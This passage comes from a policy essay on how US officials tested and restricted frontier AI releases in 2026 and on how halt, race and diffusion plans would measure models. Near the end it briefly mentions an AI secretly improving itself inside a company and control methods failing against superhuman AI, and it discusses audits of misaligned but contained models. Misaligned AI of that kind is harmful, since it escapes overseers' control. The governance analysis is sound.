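While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but said this was not how it preferred to release models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

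CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would launch the model publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the launch a green light. A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the June order and said that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

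As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI was free to refuse, but it had just watched the government take a rival's product off the market within a day. Before GPT-5.6's general release, officials examined the model, saw the results, and chose who could use it. This worked much like an approval requirement, except that no law obliged OpenAI to wait.

| Decision | Form | Government testing behind it |
|---|---|---|
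| Opposition to wider Mythos access, April | Request | None reported as the reason |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted, 12 June | Export-control directive | An NSA check of Amazon's finding, according to an official |
| GPT-5.6 limited to approved partners, late June | Request | None reported as the reason |
| Mythos 5 partly restored, 26 June | Letter from Lutnick | Lutnick cited safeguards but no published test |
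| Controls lifted, 30 June | Letter from Lutnick | CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 released widely, 9 July | Officially no permission needed | CAISI tests, with no published results reported |

Testing therefore gained influence over releases without CAISI gaining any legal power. Developers under restriction needed good results to persuade officials, and those about to launch had reason to seek them early. On 30 June, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for the tests. Google gave officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July.

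In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was also choosing which organisations could use the newest models early (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously picked the members of their own cyber defence programmes, and the June order envisaged the government and companies choosing partners together. A White House official again denied that the government approved releases.

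### A framework that outsiders could not read

A published framework might have settled what "voluntary" meant. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House showed a draft framework to Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on 4 August, but had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

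The June order explains only part of the secrecy. It classifies the hacking benchmark, and according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the threshold for covered models is classified too. There is a reasonable case for this, since a published benchmark could help attackers or let developers train for the test. But the order does not classify the framework itself, and publishing deadlines, a developer's right to reply and the rules for choosing partners would reveal little to a hacker.

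The framework would exempt lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Yet the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, as Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and a small laboratory can hardly rely on an exemption whose wording it has not seen. In September, a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

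By autumn the argument had moved to Congress. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the government to go to court before blocking a model, which is understandable given the events of June.

### Four explanations

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that the United States now has licensing in practice, because a frontier developer needs "an explicit green light from the government", whatever the June order provides. Ball compares Anthropic to a drug company that skips a voluntary safety programme and then has its medicine banned when a few patients fall ill. The comparison is a little unfair, because the programme did not yet exist and government testers had already worked on Fable's safeguards. Ball is more persuasive about procedure. The FDA has to explain a refusal in writing and a company can appeal, whereas Anthropic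 received a letter with no specific account of the danger.

In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute argues that the United States has no reliable way to measure the risks of frontier AI, no agreed process for acting on them and no institution built to do either. Without a shared measure, officials cannot tell a new danger from an old vulnerability that a more powerful model finds.

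Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting such a measure for jailbreaks. The proposal has four scores:

1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with;
3. how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
4. how easily an attacker can find out about it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score poorly on the first measure, because older models could do the same work, and probably on the second, because it was narrow. Bailey would attach a fixed response to each level of severity, which would have made the June decision much easier to predict and criticise. However, somebody other than the developers would have to check the scores.

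However, poor instruments only partly explain what went wrong. The government had people who could test Fable's safeguards, and they did so within 18 days. Officials could also have run Amazon's prompts on a few older models before sending the directive, which would have required no new science of AI risk. They either skipped this comparison or did not disclose the result, and no rule required them to run it or disclose what they found.

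Writing about the April request in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Shakeel Hashim accepts that private companies should not decide alone who gets dangerous capabilities. But Hashim objects that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so, and relied on Anthropic's fear of making a bad relationship worse. The same criticism applies equally to the GPT-5.6 request.

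It fits the June directive less well, since the Commerce Department probably did have a statute. But that statute was designed for exports that might help somebody build weapons of mass destruction, so it applies awkwardly to software vulnerabilities, and it let the department act in private. A law written for AI models could have required officials to state the danger, compare the model with others and give the company a hearing.

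Narayanan and Kapoor warned in May that power over releases tends to grow. Events moved quickly in that direction, from a request in April to a directive in June that had all three features they associate with an extraordinary intervention. But the directive lasted only 18 days, and the power behind it did not grow out of voluntary testing, because it probably came from a 2018 law and the testing framework was not ready. The Commerce Department could have sent the same letter even if Trump had never signed the June order.

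The record best supports Ball's description of the result and Hashim's explanation of it. The term "licensing regime" is slightly too strong, because the known restrictions covered a handful of models from two companies, and nobody has shown that every frontier release needed consent. But those companies did wait for officials, under rules the public could not read. The better measurement Bailey wants would have helped most if a law had required officials to use it before acting.

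Politics may also have mattered. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities and said that it had damaged the government's trust. These remarks do not prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, but they suggest that officials were judging the company as well as the model, and a benchmark cannot settle that kind of dispute.

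In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

### Can section 3(c) bind the government?

Section 3(c) could not have stopped the June directive, because it limits only how officials may use section 3. Sacks therefore overstated its reach. Two general provisions in the Federal Register text weaken section 3(c) further. Section 5(a) preserves any authority that the law gives to a department, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued for a breach of the disclaimer in section 3(c).

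A president can also revoke an order. Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or to transfer them to foreign nationals. The administration had therefore imposed a literal licence requirement ten days after Trump disclaimed licensing. It applied to foreign access rather than to release, and a company able to verify nationality could have kept serving Americans, but Anthropic could not do so, and the requirement had the effect of a recall.

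The clause has some political value. The White House cited it in July when it denied having approved GPT-5.6, and a company can quote it to officials who ask for too much. The clause may also make officials prefer private requests, which leave less of a record than a formal rule and are harder to challenge in court.

Only Congress can restrict powers that Congress has granted. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do this, but it might not prevent another directive like the one in June. The Commerce Department could justify one by citing foreign access to sensitive technology, the ordinary concern of export controls, instead of catastrophic risk.

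## Do halt, race and diffusion plans endorse the same measure?

Supporters of halt, race and diffusion plans would all fund a government office, such as CAISI, that can test advanced AI models. But they disagree about which developers must cooperate with it, who may read its findings and what officials may do about a bad finding. An office built to enforce a ban would therefore work differently from one built to inform the public or keep one country ahead.

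### What halt plans measure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would measure computing power before measuring models. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the institute's draft treaty, would prefer to limit AI systems by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They think testing the finished model is too late. Once a model capable of catastrophe exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more invasive monitoring.

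The draft treaty therefore limits training, counted in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Banned |

The American laws on incident reporting apply only above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty would ban training altogether.

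Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the reporting threshold, and two years to perform 10^24, the threshold for the ban. A small laboratory outside the monitoring system could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but evading the ban would take it two years.

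A training run between the two limits would go like this:

1. The developer reports it in advance and gives inspectors supervised access to all the code and data.
2. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, after checking that it uses only methods on an approved list.
3. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training, and can pause the run if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.
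4. The technical body can test the finished model.

Member governments may receive a summary of the test results. The technical body keeps the details secret unless its head decides that releasing them may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. These tests are mainly meant to show whether the limits on training are still low enough. The head can lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree to keep the change.

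Other proposals would restrict AI at different points. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how American law could require government approval for training a model, publishing its weights or selling access to it. Under such a law, a company could release a frontier model only once the government could assure the public that it was safe. Mark and Scher call this a sound policy but do not specifically endorse prioritizing it.

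### What race plans measure

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

The plan supports testing as part of that effort but would not require developers to submit anything. CAISI would work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models, and government agencies would prioritize hiring experts, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) welcomed the section on these evaluations. Researchers at the think tank IAPS noted that agencies would also monitor foreign frontier projects. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in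 the AI policy database AGORA, describes the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies and as supporting open-source AI.

CAISI's tasks include assessing the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. In its published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

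CAISI's next major evaluation was of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found that the model was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, performed worse than even older American models on long software and hacking tasks, and was heavily censored in Chinese. Censorship matters to a government competing for influence over the information people around the world get from software, but it would not help a treaty inspector judge how close a model was to superintelligence.

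In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then. DeepSeek estimated a gap of three to six months, and Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* cites estimates of about seven months.

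CAISI is not neutral, since part of its job is to help advance American leadership in AI, and DeepSeek has its own reasons to report a small gap. But both say DeepSeek's model is behind by months rather than years, and outsiders can check the claim because the weights are public.

### One gap, three uses

People in all three camps can use CAISI's eight-month figure, but for different purposes. Supporters of the race see it as a lead to protect. Scher and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2025, that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They concluded instead that the United States should negotiate a joint halt, because pausing alone would achieve so little.

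For a supporter of diffusion, the gap is roughly the time defenders have after a new ability appears in a closed American model and before anyone can download a model that has it. A hospital could use those months to replace vulnerable equipment. However, it needs to know the gap in hacking ability, and CAISI's figure combines many subjects. An open model could be eight months behind overall but only three months behind in hacking. The combined figure is good enough for judging who is ahead but much less useful for planning a defence.

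### What they share and what they do not

All three camps want governments to hire people who understand AI. Scher and colleagues, in the halt camp, want the United States to start now with a team that assesses existing and planned models, foreign and domestic, in a standard way. They would also fund research on pre-release and post-release tests. Frazier and Rozenshtein, in the race camp, want Congress to pass the AI Talent Act, which would bring more experts into government. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the diffusion camp, count technical expertise in government among the policies that nobody should regret.

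Tests also need computing power, and the public supply is small. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite an estimate that for every dollar the United States allocates to its shared research computing programme, private companies invest about $23,000 in AI. They also note that CISA, the agency that would warn power companies and hospitals about new kinds of attack, lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people. Restoring those jobs would help under any of the plans.

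Secure buildings and good test methods are also useful to everyone. Officials need to keep stolen or leaked weights out of criminals' hands whether they favour open models or a treaty. A good test of whether a model can break into a computer works equally well whoever pays for it.

Each camp also needs things that the others do not. Treaty inspectors would have to track chips, interview researchers and study satellite images of data centres. Diffusion advocates need survey statisticians and analysts who can investigate incidents. The main need the camps share is a well-staffed laboratory for testing models.

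| | Halt plans | Race plans | Diffusion plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials measure | Chips, training runs and research, then the abilities of permitted models | Security risks in American models; the abilities and spread of rivals' models | Use, misuse, failures and the state of defences; some abilities of models |
| Who must submit | Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 operations | Nobody; American developers cooperate by agreement | Developers disclose safety information and report harm, but need no approval |
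| Who sees the result | The treaty's technical body; member governments may get a summary | Federal agencies and the developer; the public, for many Chinese models | The public, as far as security allows |
| What a bad result triggers | A pause in training and lower limits for everyone | Nothing automatic; officials may ask for changes or a delay | Warnings, repairs and stronger defences |
| Open weights | Existing models stay in use, but large-scale retraining is banned; under an approval law, new releases need permission | Supported at home; officials assess rivals' releases | Mostly free to publish |

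The camps disagree about secrecy more than the table can show. A government following a race plan would hide its findings from China. The draft treaty would put Chinese inspectors inside American data centres and give both governments information about every declared training run. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead and might leak sensitive information. Diffusion advocates object to both arrangements because outside researchers and software makers cannot prepare for a danger that officials keep secret.

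### The same finding under three plans

Suppose an American company plans to publish the weights of a new model on 30 June. On 10 June a government test finds that the model can discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them about as well as a human expert.

Under a diffusion plan, the company still decides whether to release. Officials would first compare the model with the tools attackers already have. If the model added a lot, they would use the 20 days to look for flaws in widely used programs with it, report them to the people who can fix them, and warn hospitals and power companies. They might also ask the company to wait. If it refused, it could publish on 30 June, and anyone who had not yet installed the fixes would be exposed. Buterin would add the threat of lawsuits, which might persuade a careful company to wait but not a reckless one.

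A race government would care more about who else gained the ability. Publishing the weights would give every rival expert hacking skill for free, and this concern conflicts with the Action Plan's support for open models. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest a way to avoid such releases without a ban. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president bring companies together to make voluntary agreements for national defence. The leading laboratories could agree in advance not to release models with certain abilities, and the law would give them a defence against antitrust charges. The attorney general would first have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose.

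Such an agreement would deal with one reason companies release dangerous models, the fear that a competitor will do so first. But it would bind only the companies that joined, and a company that builds its business on open weights has little reason to join.

American officials have much less power over Chinese developers than over American ones. In July 2026, for instance, UK AISI and CAISI could publish their findings on Kimi K3 but could not delay the release of its weights. A race plan therefore restrains American developers most, even though it is meant to keep them ahead.

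Under the draft treaty, the question would come up much earlier. If training the model took more than 10^24 operations, the run would have been illegal and there would be no model to release. If it took less, inspectors could have noticed the model's hacking skill in a copy made halfway through training and paused the run. They could also lower the limit for similar models elsewhere. Under an approval law of the kind Mark and Scher describe, the company could not publish the weights until it had shown they were safe, which may be impossible for a model that hacks this well.

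The treaty gives the strongest protection in this case, but it has much greater drawbacks. It would also stop many models that could not hack anything, because it limits the amount of training rather than what the trained model can do.

### How sure must the testers be?

No test shows exactly what a model will do in the world, so officials must decide how much evidence justifies action. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that acting would prevent if the danger is real, and C the loss that acting would cause if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + H).

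The figures in this example are invented. A warning to hospitals has little downside, so let C be 1 and H be 99. Officials should then send the warning if the danger is more than 1 per cent likely. Withholding a useful model has a larger downside. If C is 25 and H is 75, officials should withhold it only if the danger is more than 25 per cent likely. A halt advocate who believes that such models lead towards extinction might keep C at 25 but set H at 10,000, and would then withhold the model if the danger was more than about 0.25 per cent likely.

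A diffusion advocate and a halt advocate could both accept a test that put the probability at 10 per cent, but the first would send the warning and allow the release, while the second would stop the release. A laboratory that reported only "pass" or "fail" would have to choose one side's threshold, so publishing its estimate and the evidence behind it would be more useful to all sides.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI catastrophes because nobody has good values for p or H. It is easier to defend for hacking, because there are records of what past attacks cost. The dispute is therefore probably easiest to settle for ordinary cyberattacks and hardest for loss of control, MIRI's main concern.

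### Can people agree on a test without agreeing why?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in a 1995 article in the Harvard Law Review that people often settle practical questions without agreeing on the theory behind them. He called the results *incompletely theorised agreements*. For example, two people may vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, one because she believes nature has value in itself and the other because the species might yield a medicine.

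This is a good reason to fund an AI testing office now. A MIRI researcher and an open-source developer are unlikely to agree about superintelligence this year, but both can support higher salaries for government testers. Requiring them to agree on a forecast first would delay the hiring and probably leave the office without support from either side.

The comparison with endangered species stops holding once the testing office has hired its staff. A law against hunting a rare bird gives both supporters most of what they want, whatever their reasons. A testing office produces findings, and someone must decide how to respond to each one. The first alarming result revives the disagreement that the supporters set aside, and they may have only days to resolve it.

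Sunstein also described the opposite kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about particular cases. Almost everyone supports free speech, for instance, but they argue about whether it covers hate speech. "Governments should understand AI better" is closer to this kind. People can easily agree on it because it doesn't address compulsory access, secrecy or the consequences of a bad result.

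Even so, the supporters could agree on more than the principle, including the tests, the salaries, the security rules and a duty to publish a summary within a fixed time. They could leave any power over releases to a separate law, so that voting for the office would not mean voting for that power.

### Does a testing office make a gate more likely?

A diffusion advocate might still object that a government with good testers will find it easier to start deciding which models can be released. Some halt advocates see the same connection and welcome it. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes easier-to-pass laws as less directly useful, "functioning more as stepping stones to more ambitious legislation".

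MIRI's *Summary* (2026) also sets out steps toward the treaty. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and research at home and sharing limited information. Next they would tell each other about major training runs in advance and make voluntary commitments. They would then test ways to verify limits on training, and finally sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical, but many opponents of a halt would accept its first measures.

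An existing testing office makes an approval system cheaper to adopt. The system needs the office, which costs M, and a rule that delays or blocks products, which costs R. Suppose M is 60, R is 50 and legislators value the system's benefits at 80. If they had to build the office too, they would reject the system because it would cost 110. Once the office exists, the rule adds only 50, so they would accept it even though their views on AI had not changed.

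However, the office also changes what legislators know. If its tests show that most models add little danger, they may decide that a gate's benefit is only 30 and reject it even at the lower price. If the tests show serious danger, the case for a gate becomes stronger, as it should. Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to learn from evidence, so they have little reason to object to this. They have more reason to fear that officials will use the office as an excuse to act when the evidence is weak.

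Law may also slow the process down. Mark and Scher think that Congress would have to pass a new statute before an agency could approve models, because courts do not let agencies claim such important powers under older laws. That requirement would apply even if the government had a skilled testing office. But the June directive against Anthropic suggests that this protection has gaps, because officials issued it without a new statute or a mature testing programme.

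The National Transportation Safety Board has remained an adviser for half a century, partly because another agency already certified aircraft. AI has no equivalent regulator, so after a disaster Congress might well turn to the testing office to fill that role.

Halt advocates also take a risk, because a government that tests every model and finds nothing alarming may conclude that the problem is under control. Scher and colleagues warn that waiting makes a later halt harder, since more chips spread around the world and governments may build secret data centres. They also report an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a limit of 10^24 operations would allow models that originally needed about 8 × 10^25, because 3^4 is 81. Several years of testing without limits could therefore give halt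 advocates excellent information but leave it too late for a treaty to work.

### What two forecasting camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published by Asterisk in November 2025, is an attempt by the writers who disagree most publicly about the pace of AI to state what they share. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues worked on it with three people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft. The paper grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

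They did so by separating the next few years from what comes later. Both groups think AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", which they define as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Both think strong AGI within a decade would not be normal at all. The *AI 2027* group gave median dates for it of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon and believed it would have to develop through slow contact with the real world rather than inside a laboratory.

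The joint text goes further on policy than either of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays. It supports a government role in evaluating models, especially where national security is involved. It also says that independent auditors should examine AI systems regularly during training and again at the end, that developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and that AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Both groups want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company.

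This is real agreement about measurement, and it fills a gap in the normal technology programme, which includes little about testing models before release. It also covers the danger that adoption surveys miss. But the authors do not say who would choose the auditors, whether a company could release a model that failed an audit, or what a government should do if it found an intelligence explosion under way. They do not mention licences or open weights.

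*AI 2027* predicts that methods of control other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor rely heavily on those methods. An audit showing that a model was misaligned but contained might therefore reassure Narayanan and Kapoor but alarm the *AI 2027* forecasters. Their joint text also represents two groups of forecasters rather than the three policy camps, and neither MIRI nor the White House signed it.

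### Keeping the options open

A more detailed proposal came from the Institute for Law and AI in April 2026. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) defines its strategy as preserving democratic governments' ability "to make good decisions" about transformative AI as circumstances change. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now, but quickly build the institutions, channels of information and legal powers they might need later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

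1. AI as significant as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle its risks and benefits.
3. A technology with such military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. The necessary institutions take years to build.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends compulsory reports to government, public disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. It would also write CAISI into law and increase its funding, which it estimates is about a tenth of what Britain's testing institute gets. It also suggests a reserve of private experts the government could call on in an emergency, and rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

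They leave out broader emergency powers because earlier research had largely convinced them that governments might use control over AI to concentrate power. Their example is the government's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials seemed to be using such powers to punish the company. Without those powers, most of the plan would give officials knowledge rather than control over releases, which makes it much easier for a diffusion advocate to accept.

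Winter and Bullock argue that people who want stricter rules should support these policies because the policies can pass now and supporters can keep campaigning for more. That is sensible advice for a halt advocate, but it also confirms the suspicion that some supporters will treat the testing office as a first step. Bullock (2026) acknowledges that libertarians may see the plan as giving the government new powers and hoping it will not invent reasons to use them. He replies that companies may prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action, but he cannot promise that nobody will abuse those powers.

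Jack Clark, who made the early case for government monitoring with Jess Whittlestone and now works at Anthropic, agrees with all the recommendations. But in *Import AI 456* he doubts the claim that such modest powers are hard to abuse, because a determined government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters imagined. The June directive, issued soon afterwards, is a good example, since officials probably relied on a law written for weapons exports to restrict a chatbot.

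Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on preparation, a conclusion that depends heavily on the first assumption. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy over several decades can support the same reports and audits, but has little reason to spend so much on them. The plan also doesn't specify what evidence would show that it was time to regulate, or who would decide. A rule triggered by a specified event would answer this, but only if the three camps could agree on the event.

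Waiting can also close off options. Winter and Bullock want laboratories to guard their models closely, because a government loses the choice of how to use a model once a foreign power has stolen the weights. It loses that choice too when a company publishes the weights itself. To keep every option open, a government would have to prevent the release of the most dangerous open models, which is the one power most diffusion advocates refuse to give it.
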